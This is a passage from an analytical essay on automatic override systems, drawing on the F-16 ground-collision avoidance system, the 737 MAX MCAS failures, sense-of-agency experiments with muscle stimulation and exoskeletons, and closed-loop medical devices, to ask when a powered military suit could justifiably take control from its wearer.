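The software runs throughout the flight. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path over that map, and builds a profile of the ground nearby. It also models the escape manoeuvre to estimate how long the aircraft can continue before a hard pull-up would be too late to avoid the ground. Just before that point, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

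In 2016 the system saved a student who had passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. He had less than four seconds left, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that he regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and pulled harder himself, so the override became shared control.

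The designers gave the system three rules and ranked them:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not impede. It must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Avoiding collisions is the collision-avoidance system's lowest priority. If it were the highest, the system would pull up earlier and more often, and pilots would have good reason to turn it off. Pilots choose whether the system is on during a flight, and Lockheed Martin also lists a pilot override.

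Pilots can usually see a takeover coming. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, move towards each other on the transparent display in front of the pilot and meet when the system is about to act. A pilot who is awake and paying attention can pull up first.

### The nuisance budget

A nuisance activation is a protective takeover that the person judges unnecessary or too early. Engineers could not calculate what would annoy a fighter pilot, so in 1997 an American and Swedish team measured it in flight. Pilots flew towards the ground under different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

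The team defined a nuisance takeover by time, where earlier efforts had used height above the ground. Height alone is a poor guide, since a jet flying level at 100 metres may be safe while one diving through 2,000 metres may be seconds from impact. Niedober and colleagues report that a takeover was acceptable if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last point at which a hard recovery would just clear the ground. This interval is the nuisance budget. At 600 miles an hour, a jet travels about 400 metres in 1.5 seconds.

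The engineers used the 1.5 seconds as an allowance for error. The map, the sensors and the model of the recovery are all slightly inaccurate, so the software has to start the recovery early enough to compensate. It could start one second early to cover one second of error without bothering the pilot, but if the errors could add up to two seconds, it would have to intrude on normal flying or risk starting too late. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues describe the 1.5 seconds more simply, as the moment at which the system acts, but Niedober and colleagues' account better explains why the accuracy of the map matters so much.

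Setting the limit this way also makes the takeover more likely to be right. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system did not act sooner than they would have. A pilot whose aircraft reaches the trigger point has therefore already waited longer than pilots normally do, which suggests something is wrong.

### Tests, trust and saves

The final development programme, which ended in autumn 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.2 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). But real emergencies may include broken sensors or untested conditions. Flights aimed at the ground also cannot show how often the system will interrupt a pilot who does not need it.

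The often-quoted figure of 98 percent is a design estimate, not a success rate measured in service. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) write in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the developers designed Auto-GCAS so that it would have prevented up to 98 percent of past ground collisions.

Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots for 20 to 60 minutes each. The system's ability to avoid false alarms affected the pilots' trust most. They also liked the chevrons and that the recovery was the one pilots learn in training. These pilots were unusually well informed, since all had flown with the system and half had worked with it for at least two and a half years. Koltai and colleagues found less enthusiasm among some decision-makers, who still believed that good pilots don't crash. The programme's supporters therefore promoted the system as an improvement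 in combat as well as safety.

Ordinary F-16 pilots took longer to persuade. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of surveys and interviews at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). In the first year, trust varied widely and was moderate at best. Pilots knew little about the system, and some units flew with it switched off. By the third year trust was very high, helped by a widely shared video of the student's rescue. Pilots had also practised with a related function that lets them order the same recovery themselves. The surveys reached 142 pilots in the first year and 77 in the third, so changes in who answered may explain some of the rise.

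The latest dated count is from 2022, when the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives an undated total of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The totals may differ because the pages date from different years, but there is also disagreement about what counts as a save.

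Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains why the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22s saved by the software, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one, from June 2020. The F-22's version works from a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, which makes it harder to determine whether a crash was really coming. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the software never took the controls. An alert sounded when the aircraft was 1,540 feet above the Gulf of Mexico, and the disoriented pilot recovered without further help. The Safety Center counted this as a save because, without the alert, the pilot would probably have hit the water or gone below the 1,000-foot minimum.

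Even on the strictest count, the system has saved about a dozen people who would probably have died. That is good evidence of benefit, but a full assessment would also need the number of unnecessary takeovers. Lyons reports growing concern in the second year about a new kind of nuisance activation, and by the third year engineers were preparing a fix.

The US Navy has also found the record convincing. In 2026 it decided to install Auto-GCAS on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. The Navy had already acknowledged in budget documents that the system could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades, Aviation Week reported in *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025).

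The Marine Corps has a related system for its older Hornets that takes over only if the pilot fails to respond to visible and audible warnings. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes 64 test flights. Sixteen of them tested the "do not impede" rule by checking, over flat desert and mountains, that the system would not warn or act without cause.

### Will pilots fly closer to the limit?

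A pilot who expects a rescue may take more risks. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots could come to treat Auto-GCAS as a combat tool and fly more aggressively. The chevrons could encourage this because they show how much room is left. Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) and found that the chevrons could change how they fly. By the third year of the surveys, pilots were using the chevrons when strafing (diving to fire guns at targets on the ground). This new use does not establish that they flew lower or pulled up later.

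If the system prevented 98 percent of crashes, pilots would have to get into fifty times as many potentially fatal dives for as many to die as without it. That seems unlikely, but the calculation assumes that the system is on and working, and that new, riskier habits lead to the same kinds of crash as before. If the chevrons fail, a pilot who has learned to rely on them is worse off than before.

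### When the protection fails

Auto-GCAS failed on an F-16 in South Korea in May 2023. Eleven seconds after the jet took off into thick cloud, it lost part of its electrical power. Within thirty seconds it had lost its main navigation system, its radio and Auto-GCAS, with no messages to warn the pilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). The main and backup instruments showed the horizon in different places. The pilot could not activate an automatic recovery either, and ejected at 710 feet.

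The accident board blamed the power failure's effect on the instruments, together with the weather. It did not list the loss of Auto-GCAS as a cause, and nobody can be sure the system would have saved the aircraft. Still, the power failure that disoriented the pilot also disabled the system meant to protect against that. A suit would have the same weakness if its normal assistance and emergency protection relied on the same battery or motion sensor.

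Auto-GCAS at least failed by doing nothing, whereas the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner failed by acting. MCAS lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up, but after a five-second pause MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In March 2019, a second crash killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. That crew knew about MCAS and cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, but the aircraft was flying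 too fast for them to move the tail far enough by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS compares both sensors, allows only one push for each apparent stall, and limits that push so that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. All three changes would also apply to a powered suit. The limit on repetition may be the least obvious. When a person reverses a machine's action, the reversal is evidence that the machine was wrong, and the original MCAS did not use that evidence. The evidence is weaker if the person may be confused. A disoriented pilot might fight a correct recovery, so a designer cannot make every takeover give way at the first resistance.

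### A threshold for taking over

The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that harm will occur if the machine does nothing, H the size of that harm, and W the cost of a wrong takeover. Assume for now that a takeover always prevents the harm and costs nothing when it is right. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of p·H, and taking over has an expected cost of (1 − p)·W. The machine should act when

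p·H > (1 − p)·W

which rearranges to

p > W/(W + H)

Only the ratio of W to H matters, so H can be set at 100. If an unnecessary takeover only interrupts a pilot for a few seconds, W might be 5, and the machine should act when the probability of harm exceeds about 5 percent. If a wrong movement could get a soldier shot, W might be 60, and the threshold rises to 37.5 percent. These values of W are illustrative because nobody has measured it for a suit.

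Auto-GCAS waits until a crash is much more likely than 5 percent. This is consistent with the rule because the system can wait before deciding. While a recovery would still work, waiting does almost no harm and gives the pilot time to pull up. The threshold therefore applies at the last moment when a takeover can still succeed. By then most alert pilots have already acted, so the remaining cases are likely to be real emergencies.

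W also includes later consequences, such as any crashes the system can no longer prevent because a nuisance activation led a pilot to switch it off. W varies with the situation too. Lyons found that some F-16 pilots turned Auto-GCAS off for formation flights, where an unexpected climb could presumably endanger nearby aircraft.

The basic rule lets a suit take over too readily, because it assumes that takeovers always work and that correct ones do no harm. A suit that locked a soldier's knees at the edge of a real drop would prevent the fall but could leave him standing in the open under fire. The table shows how the threshold changes when H is 100 and these assumptions fail.

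| Assumption about the takeover | Threshold if W = 5 | Threshold if W = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Always works, and costs nothing when right | 4.8% | 37.5% |
| Works half the time, and costs nothing when right | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| Always works, but costs W even when right | 5% | 60% |
| Works half the time, and costs W even when right | 10% | Never justified |

The assumptions make little difference when W is small, and the machine should act on fairly weak evidence in every row. But they can determine whether a takeover is ever worthwhile when W is large. In the bottom-right case, the machine should not act even if harm is certain, because the takeover has an expected benefit of 50 and a downside of 60.

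### What carries over to infantry

Auto-GCAS does not need to infer what the pilot intends, because practically no pilot wants to hit the ground. But soldiers often do things on purpose that look like accidents. A soldier who drops suddenly may be taking cover, and one who steps off a wall may be jumping. A suit that stopped either movement could cause an injury.

The aircraft also has a reliable map and a reliable escape, because terrain rarely changes and a hard climb takes a jet away from almost any hill. On foot, a trench or a heap of rubble may be only hours old, and no single movement is safe everywhere. A soldier who stops may be left exposed, and one who steps back may step on a second mine.

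A suit would also have less time to act. A walking foot is in the air for roughly 0.4 seconds, and in that time the suit would have to detect the danger, decide whether to intervene and brake the leg. That would leave little room for a nuisance budget of 1.5 seconds. If the suit acted before the foot left the ground, it would have to predict a step that the soldier might not take.

When a danger is rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose one step in 10,000 on a patrol would hit a tripwire, and a sensor detects 95 percent of those steps but also wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. Over 10,000 steps, it would flag about 100 safe steps and, on average, slightly less than one dangerous one. The probability that an alarm is real would be just under 1 percent, too low to justify a takeover even when W is 5. For an alarm to meet the threshold at that W, the sensor could wrongly flag no more than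 about one safe step in 530. With W at 60, the limit would be about one in 6,300. Medical sensors that look for rare emergencies have the same problem with false alarms.

A wrong takeover may also harm people other than the wearer. In a single-seat fighter, the pilot usually benefits from a correct takeover and bears most of the inconvenience of a wrong one. If a suit stops the first soldier through a doorway, the people behind him may be trapped in the line of fire. W has to include the danger to them, even if the suit cannot detect where they are.

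The case for takeover is stronger in places that resemble the cockpit. In a supply depot, engineers can map the loading platforms, nobody is shooting, and an unnecessary stop delays the worker by a few seconds. A suit that stops workers at the edge of a platform could reasonably use a low threshold for taking over. Balance support may also justify a low threshold, because a brief, weak push at the ankle does less damage when it is mistaken than a mistakenly locked knee does. Even a small push can matter on a narrow ledge, so it may need a different threshold there.

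An army could use the method behind the nuisance budget before copying any of its numbers. Soldiers could approach padded drops at different speeds, in darkness and under heavy packs, while researchers recorded when they stopped themselves. Engineers could then set the suit to act later than nearly all of those soldiers did, if it could still stop the leg in time. If it could not, the suit would either interrupt soldiers who were about to stop anyway or act too late to help. These trials would also miss soldiers who run towards an edge because staying where they are is more dangerous. In combat, it would be safer to start with a warning and keep the takeover switched off until trials had shown how often it was wrong.

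## Do people still feel in control when a machine moves them?

The balance experiments with powered boots did not establish whether the wearers felt that they had kept themselves upright. Other researchers have studied this feeling, called the sense of agency, by making people's fingers and arms move and asking them whose movement it was. People often feel that they acted themselves if the machine does what they already wanted to do, close to when they would have done it. The feeling nearly disappears when the machine acts much too early or against their decision.

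The feeling can also be weak when no machine is involved. In experiments with junior officer cadets and privates, a standard measure of agency was no higher when they chose freely than when they followed orders. A soldier's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence of who or what controlled a movement. The research is limited, because the machine experiments mostly tested students making simple movements in a laboratory, and no machine moved the soldiers in the military studies.

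### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure agency is to ask participants to rate it after each movement, typically on a scale from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). The ratings are easy to interpret, but people like to take credit for good results. They may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, a problem that *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* raises.

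Ratings also depend on what else a participant experiences in the same session. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) retested a form of muscle stimulation from an earlier study and got lower agency ratings than that study had. They think this is because their participants compared it only with conditions in which nothing forced them to move. They also cite *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (Nagai, Matsui and colleagues, 2024), in which ratings for one kind of stimulation differed between two parts of the study. Scores from different experiments may therefore not be directly comparable.

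The main alternative, intentional binding, avoids asking about control. The participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the interval between them. People tend to judge the interval as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something made their finger move. If the tone comes after 500 milliseconds and the participant estimates 420, then:

binding = estimated interval − actual interval = 420 − 500 = −80 ms

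Researchers take a more negative number as a sign of stronger agency. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) prefer this method because self-serving answers distort direct ratings of agency.

Researchers disagree about what binding shows. *Interplay of Agency and Ownership*, which tested binding with an artificial hand, warns that the effect may come partly from how the brain combines information from different senses, which need not involve agency. The two methods also agree only loosely. *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020), which tested assisted reaching, found a correlation of −0.41 between ratings and errors in time estimates. The correlation has the expected sign, but the two measures shared only about 17 percent of their variation.

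One explanation is that the methods measure different things. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* distinguishes a feeling of agency, which may not reach consciousness, from a judgement of agency, which involves reasoning about causes. In its example, a man in a firing squad may doubt whether his rifle held a live round, but he is likely to know whether he pulled the trigger. Experiments with muscle stimulation suggest that people can become unsure even of whether they made a movement themselves.

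### Moving a finger before its owner does

Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) sends a current through the skin that makes a muscle contract whether or not the person intends it. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) tested how early a machine can start a person's movement while the person still feels responsible for it. Twelve people tapped a touchscreen with the ring finger as fast as they could whenever a target appeared. Each person did 50 trials, and in each trial the current arrived at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target and 400 milliseconds after it. Vibrating motors on the arm disguised the tingling from the current.

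Across the 600 trials, the ratings depended heavily on timing. When the current arrived within 10 milliseconds of the target, the finger tapped faster than anyone can react to a light, and people rated their agency at 1.25 out of 7 on average. When it arrived about 300 milliseconds after the target, the average was 6.81, but by then the current no longer made them faster. The researchers fitted a curve to the results in between, written here so that agency falls as the machine acts earlier:

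A = 1 / (1 + e^(k·(g − g₀)))

A is the agency rating rescaled from 0 to 1, and g is how many milliseconds faster the tap is than the person's usual reaction time. The fitted value of g₀, the gain at which A falls to one half, was 77.6 milliseconds, and the fitted value of k, which sets the steepness of the curve, was 0.017. On this curve, agency is 0.79 with no gain in speed, 0.65 with a gain of 40 milliseconds and 0.20 with a gain of 160 milliseconds.

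The researchers recommended sending the current 160 milliseconds after the target. They assumed a normal reaction time of 280 milliseconds and allowed 40 for the current to produce a tap, so the gain was 280 − 160 − 40 = 80 milliseconds. This timing is a compromise, because at 80 milliseconds the curve has fallen to about its midpoint. The gain also depends on the person's reaction time. If a tired soldier took 340 milliseconds to react, the same timing would produce a gain of 140 milliseconds, and the curve would put his agency at only 0.26.

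A second experiment tested how a person's intention affects their sense of agency when the machine moves them. Twelve new participants received the current at 160 milliseconds in two conditions. In one they tried to tap, and in the other they relaxed and let the current move the finger. Reaction times did not differ significantly between the two, which suggests that the current set the timing in both. But participants rated their agency significantly higher when they tried to tap than when they relaxed, where the average rating was only 1.1. Intending to tap was enough for them to feel that a tap started by the machine was at least partly their own.

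Some participants did not notice that the machine had moved them. After the first experiment, one said they had not noticed the current moving them in the trials they rated 7, though in many of those trials the current had acted before they could. When people tapped by themselves and felt only a harmless tingle, their average rating was 6.4, so for some of them the tingle alone slightly weakened the feeling of control.

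Kasahara and his colleagues relied on ratings rather than binding because people often pressed the screen themselves just after the current had made them tap it, so a time estimate could have reflected either movement. They also deliberately told everyone to tap every time, which left participants nothing to decide. A soldier would sometimes decide not to move, and a suit would have to handle that.

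In a 2021 follow-up, *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, Kasahara, Takada and colleagues tested whether this kind of stimulation could train people to react faster. They first repeated the timing experiment on 18 people with a more precise touch sensor. A gain of 40 milliseconds in reaction time kept agency above the midpoint of the scale for 15 of them. The researchers think the better sensor explains why this figure is lower than the earlier 80 milliseconds. The same gain did not keep agency above the midpoint for the other three, which suggests that a timing chosen for the average soldier would feel wrong to some.

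The researchers then trained people with the current arriving with the light, 40 milliseconds before the person's own reaction, or after that reaction. Only the people trained with the 40-millisecond timing were faster after taking the device off, by about 8 milliseconds. The researchers conclude that preserving agency is the key to this improvement. But the late current presumably preserved agency too, and it brought no improvement, so the training seems to require both a faster movement and a feeling of having made it. The researchers describe the effect as adaptation, a form of learning that lasts for minutes, which is too short to be of much use to an army.

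### When the person decides not to move

A machine that stimulates a muscle at a preset time will move someone who has just decided to stay still. Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes avoided this by using a magnetic coil on the head to stimulate the brain area that controls movement, too weakly to cause movement. Their 12 participants reported significantly more agency than with muscle stimulation, and not significantly less than with a sham pulse aimed at an unrelated part of the brain. However, agency is easier to preserve when the machine does so little. The main test found no significant effect on reaction time (p = 0.097), and an alternative analysis suggested a gain of only about 8 milliseconds.

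In *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the person's own muscle triggers the stimulation. Electrodes on the forearm detect the first electrical activity in the muscle that bends the fingers, and within 0.3 milliseconds the device sends a current into the same muscle. This can still save time, because a muscle's electrical activity begins tens of milliseconds before it produces measurable movement or force. A voluntary contraction also tends to activate slow muscle fibres first, whereas the current activates slow and fast ones together, so force builds up sooner. In a simple test, 12 people reacted in 175 milliseconds on average with the device and 199 without it.

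The same people then took a go/no-go test, in which they had to tap for a green light and keep still for a red one. The researchers compared the new device with stimulation at a preset time that was adjusted for each person, as in Kasahara's original study. The preset version sent a current in every trial, even when the light was red.

| | Current triggered by the person's muscle | Current at a preset time |
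|---|---|---|
| Agency when the person should tap (out of 7) | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Agency when the person should keep still (out of 7) | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Trials with the correct response | 89.2% | 50.4% |

Participants could rarely resist the preset current, so they tapped in nearly every trial and were right about half the time. Eight of the 12 said it took over their agency when they were meant to keep still. Three also said they had lost interest in the task, and one of them would "just go loose" because the current was going to come anyway. Three comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that soldiers might stop trying to control their own movements if a suit often overrode them.

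The muscle-triggered device protected people's decisions much better, but it made errors in about 11 percent of trials, which the researchers attribute to the device switching on when it shouldn't have. They tested it only on simple finger movements at a desk. A soldier who is running and carrying a load uses many muscles at once, which would make false triggers harder to avoid.

Waiting for the person's muscles to act also limits what the machine can do. It cannot catch someone who slips, because the muscles respond too late, and it would speed up a mistaken movement rather than stop it. The design that best preserves the sense of agency does so by giving up overrides, so it cannot protect the wearer the way an automatic recovery system protects a pilot.

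### Help towards a goal and force against it

Stimulation experiments last a fraction of a second, but a suit would push on its wearer throughout a movement. Endo and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, came closer to this in an experiment where 22 people pushed a handle to move a cursor to one of three targets. In one set of trials, a motor briefly pushed the handle towards the correct target with a force of up to 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram object. In another set it pushed towards a wrong target, and in a third it added no force.

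On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated their agency at 0.76 with no added force, 0.68 with a push towards the correct target and 0.56 with a push towards a wrong one. Only the difference between no force and a wrong push was statistically significant. The cursor moved with a delay, and participants estimated its length after each trial as a test of binding. They underestimated it by an average of 78 milliseconds with a correct push, 56 with no force and 47 with a wrong push. The force had no significant overall effect on these estimates (p = 0.115), although a difference appeared at the shorter delays.

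The two methods therefore produced different rankings of the conditions. Ratings were highest when people moved without help, while the time estimates, if they show anything, suggest that correct help strengthened agency. The wrong push ranked last by both methods, even though people supplied slightly more of the force that moved the handle in that condition (80 percent, against 77 percent with correct help). The share of the work people did evidently did not determine how much control they felt.

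Correct help can also reduce agency. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), Collier, Narayan and Admoni of Carnegie Mellon University had 24 people steer a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. The arm was mounted on a table, so it didn't push on the participants' bodies. Software blended the person's direction with the machine's, and the researchers varied the machine's share from 0 to 1. Even at 1, the arm moved only while the person was using the joystick.

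As the machine's share of control rose, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less agency. Across trials, agency scores correlated positively with path length (r = 0.52). The shorter paths are unsurprising, because the researchers had given the machine the object's location and it always headed straight there. A suit worn on patrol would have to guess its wearer's goal, so it could reduce his sense of agency without improving his performance.

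Collier and colleagues cite several other studies in which more automation increased agency, including one in which people took credit for an improvement even though they knew a machine had helped. One possible reason the results differ is how visible the machine's corrections are. Someone who pushes a joystick left and sees the arm move right has clear evidence that the machine intervened. Collier and colleagues found that agency tended to be lower when the angle between the commanded direction and the arm's actual direction was larger. They suggest that a machine could monitor this angle as it works. A suit might similarly compare its wearer's push with the resulting movement, but someone would first have to show that a measure tested with a joystick also works on a body.

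Not all participants wanted maximum control. When they could set the machine's share with a dial, they switched the help off in only about 5 percent of trials and kept it near maximum in about 20 percent. In more than half, the average setting was close to 0.5. But the dial started at 0.5, which may have drawn people towards that value, and in two-thirds of trials they did not change the setting during the trial.

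Automation can weaken agency without changing a person's movements. Berberian and colleagues (2012) divided the tasks in an aircraft simulation between a person and a computer in different proportions. According to Endo and colleagues, binding varied with the computer's share, although the computer never disturbed the participants' own actions. Collier and colleagues cite the study as a case where more automation reduced agency. A soldier whose suit plans the route might likewise feel less in control, even if he takes every step himself.

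Only one of these studies used a worn exoskeleton that moved people according to its own goals. In *Towards Understanding the Design of Shared Bodily Control via Exoskeleton-based Play*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted 16 young adults with a motorised frame on one arm and had them play three video games. In the first, the machine played table tennis by moving the player's arm. In the second, it moved one arm to compete against the other. In the third, each arm controlled one wing of a bird, and the machine copied the player's free arm until the bird was about to hit a pipe, then took over.

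In interviews afterwards, all 16 players reported some loss of agency. They felt most opposed in the second game, where the machine played against them. The machine never moved the arm they were competing with, so a conflict of goals can apparently disturb the feeling of control even without physical interference. In the first game the machine made every movement, but some players still felt that the arm was part of them. Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, likewise list alignment with the user's aims, along with timing and predictability, as part of what shapes people's feeling of control.

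The bird game is the closest of the three to a protective suit, because the machine took over only to prevent a crash. One participant still objected that the machine should support players, not override them. Several stopped paying attention to the arm the machine controlled, and some found this helpful because they could concentrate on the other arm. A soldier might also find this helpful, but would then be less likely to notice when the suit did something wrong. The study had no ratings, time estimates or comparison group, so it describes these experiences but cannot show how common they are.

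### Agency under orders

Soldiers also differ from laboratory volunteers because they act under orders. In a 2016 experiment by Caspar and colleagues, one volunteer could give another a painful electric shock for a little money. The volunteer either chose freely or took orders from the experimenter. Each key press produced a tone, and the volunteer estimated the delay between the two. Orders weakened binding and reduced the brain's response to the tone. The researchers call this a "coercion effect", but they could not ethically threaten anyone, so the experiment tested obedience to instructions.

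When one person orders another to act, both can apparently have a weaker sense of having done it. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when they received orders than when they chose freely, and commanders had a reduced sense of agency too.

The 2020 study used the same kind of task to compare 38 junior officer cadets with 39 civilian students. The researchers converted each person's time estimates into standard deviations from that person's own average. A lower score means stronger binding. The civilians scored clearly lower when they chose freely (−0.168) than under orders (0.106). The cadets showed no significant difference, and their data were about four times as likely if orders had no effect as if orders had an effect. It made no difference whether a military officer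 or a civilian gave the orders.

The finding that orders made no difference to the cadets' scores could mean that they kept their sense of agency under orders. The researchers conclude instead that the cadets had less sense of agency even when free to choose, because their free-choice score of −0.026 was significantly weaker than the civilians'. That conclusion is less secure than the finding about orders, because scores measured from each person's own average are well suited to comparing one person's free and ordered choices but less suited to comparing the overall sense of agency between groups.

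A second experiment compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets resembled the civilians, with stronger binding when they chose freely (−0.127) than under orders (0.087). Neither the junior cadets nor the privates showed a significant difference. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, with its emphasis on personal accountability, may strengthen the sense of agency. They also checked whether cadets with little sense of agency drop out before they become seniors, but the junior cadets who stayed had less agency than those who left. The experiment compared different people at one point in their careers, so showing what the training does would require following the same cadets for years.

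Brain recordings in both experiments showed that junior cadets had a weaker response to the tone under orders, even though their time estimates did not change. Orders therefore affected at least how their brains processed the results of their actions.

*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025), a more recent brain-imaging study, compared 53 cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 56 civilians. The experimenter told all of them they could disobey orders to give someone shocks. The cadets refused less often than the civilians did, and when they refused, their time estimates indicated a weaker sense of agency, even though giving up a small payment to avoid hurting someone is a clear personal choice. But Tricoche and colleagues also note two earlier studies that found the same sense of agency in officer cadets and civilians, so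 it is not settled that military life weakens it.

None of these experiments tested people who were under orders while a machine moved them. A private used to acting on command might be slower to notice that a suit had started a movement, or it might bother him less because he is used to outside control. The effect may also differ between privates and officers.

### What a soldier's own account can establish

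If a suit stops a soldier's leg at about the moment he wanted to stop, he may honestly tell an investigator that he stopped himself. Some of Kasahara's participants said the same about taps that an electric current had started. A soldier might also stop his own leg on an order and feel that it was hardly his own act. His answer wouldn't establish whether he or the suit stopped the leg in either case. Whether a lost feeling of control should reduce his blame is a separate question.

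The suit's own records would be better evidence. If the suit logged both the motor's force and the soldier's muscle activity, an investigator could see which came first. But muscles also contract by reflex, so early activity would not prove that he had decided to stop. Late activity would not rule out an intention to stop, either. In Kasahara's second experiment, people tapped at about the same time whether they were trying to or not.

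High agency ratings would not show that a suit respects its wearer's autonomy either. A manufacturer could time the suit's actions so well that soldiers rarely noticed them, and the ratings would improve even as the machine took over more decisions. An army should therefore be wary of using comfort or a feeling of control as its main test of whether soldiers remain in charge.

It is also unclear how well the laboratory findings would hold in combat. Each stimulation study tested 12 to 18 people on finger taps, and mistakes had no consequences. A frightened soldier may pay less attention to his own movements, but a hard shove from a hip motor is more noticeable than a twitch of the ring finger. These differences could affect the results in opposite ways.

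Trials with soldiers in suits could measure the problem more directly. On a safe course, the suit would stop the soldier's leg at random times in some trials and not in others. After each stop, the soldier would say whether he or the suit had caused it, and researchers would compare his answers with the recordings. The share of wrong answers would show how often soldiers' feeling of control was mistaken, whereas an average rating shows only how strong that feeling is.

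## May a suit treat a wounded soldier without asking?

A suit can't take back a drug once it is in a soldier's blood, whereas a soldier whose leg it wrongly stops can step forward again a moment later. But treatment is also the easiest override to justify, because a badly wounded soldier may be unconscious, alone and minutes from death.

Medical ethics allows a medic to treat an unconscious soldier who is bleeding to death, and a suit that did so as reliably would have much the same justification. No publicly known suit can do this. The nearest devices have worked on anaesthetised pigs, silicone limbs and healthy volunteers holding their breath. A conscious soldier is a different case, because a suit could ask him first.

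### From measurement to dose

In closed-loop treatment, a device measures the body, decides on a dose or action and delivers it without a human step. Pinsky, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport*, describe a controller called ReFit, which treats shock caused by blood loss. It works in five steps:

1. Sensing. A catheter in an artery measures blood pressure and heart rate continuously.
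2. Diagnosis. The software compares them with set thresholds: a mean pressure below 60 mmHg and a heart rate above 110 beats a minute.
3. Choice. It starts with blood and calcium, then selects salt solution or norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels.
4. Delivery. Four computer-controlled pumps give the treatment.
5. Check. After five minutes of treatment, the software waits five minutes, measures for another five and starts again.

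The dose of salt solution depends on how much the pulse pressure, the gap between the highest and lowest pressure in a heartbeat, varies over 20 seconds:

variation = (largest pulse pressure − smallest) / average

A large variation in pulse pressure suggests that the heart would pump more if it had more fluid. If the pulse pressure swings between 24 and 36 mmHg around an average of 30, the variation is 40 percent and the dose under the rule is 8 millilitres per kilogram, or 640 millilitres for an 80-kilogram soldier. If the variation is below 10 percent, the soldier gets no fluid under the rule.

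Many devices stop partway through these steps. A monitor only measures, like the software in *Enhancing Trauma Care*, which estimates blood volume from an optical pulse signal. An advisory device recommends a dose for the medic to give. *Evaluation of a Proportional–Integral–Derivative Controller for Hemorrhage Resuscitation* also lists an intermediate arrangement, before full automation, that keeps a medic in the loop.

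### An injector for stopped breathing

Opioids such as fentanyl can kill by stopping breathing, and naloxone quickly reverses the effect. *Closed-loop wearable naloxone injector system* (Chan, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a device built for people who might overdose alone. Two motion sensors on the abdomen track the wearer's breathing. If they detect no breathing or other movement for 15 seconds, a small motor presses the button on a commercial injector, which delivers naloxone under the skin.

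Unneeded naloxone can cause withdrawal in people who use opioids, so the researchers tested the sensors and the injector on different groups. At a supervised injection facility in Vancouver, 25 people wore the sensors while they took their own drugs. On average, the sensors measured breathing rate to within 1.7 breaths a minute of a chest belt's reading. Two people briefly stopped breathing, but nobody overdosed.

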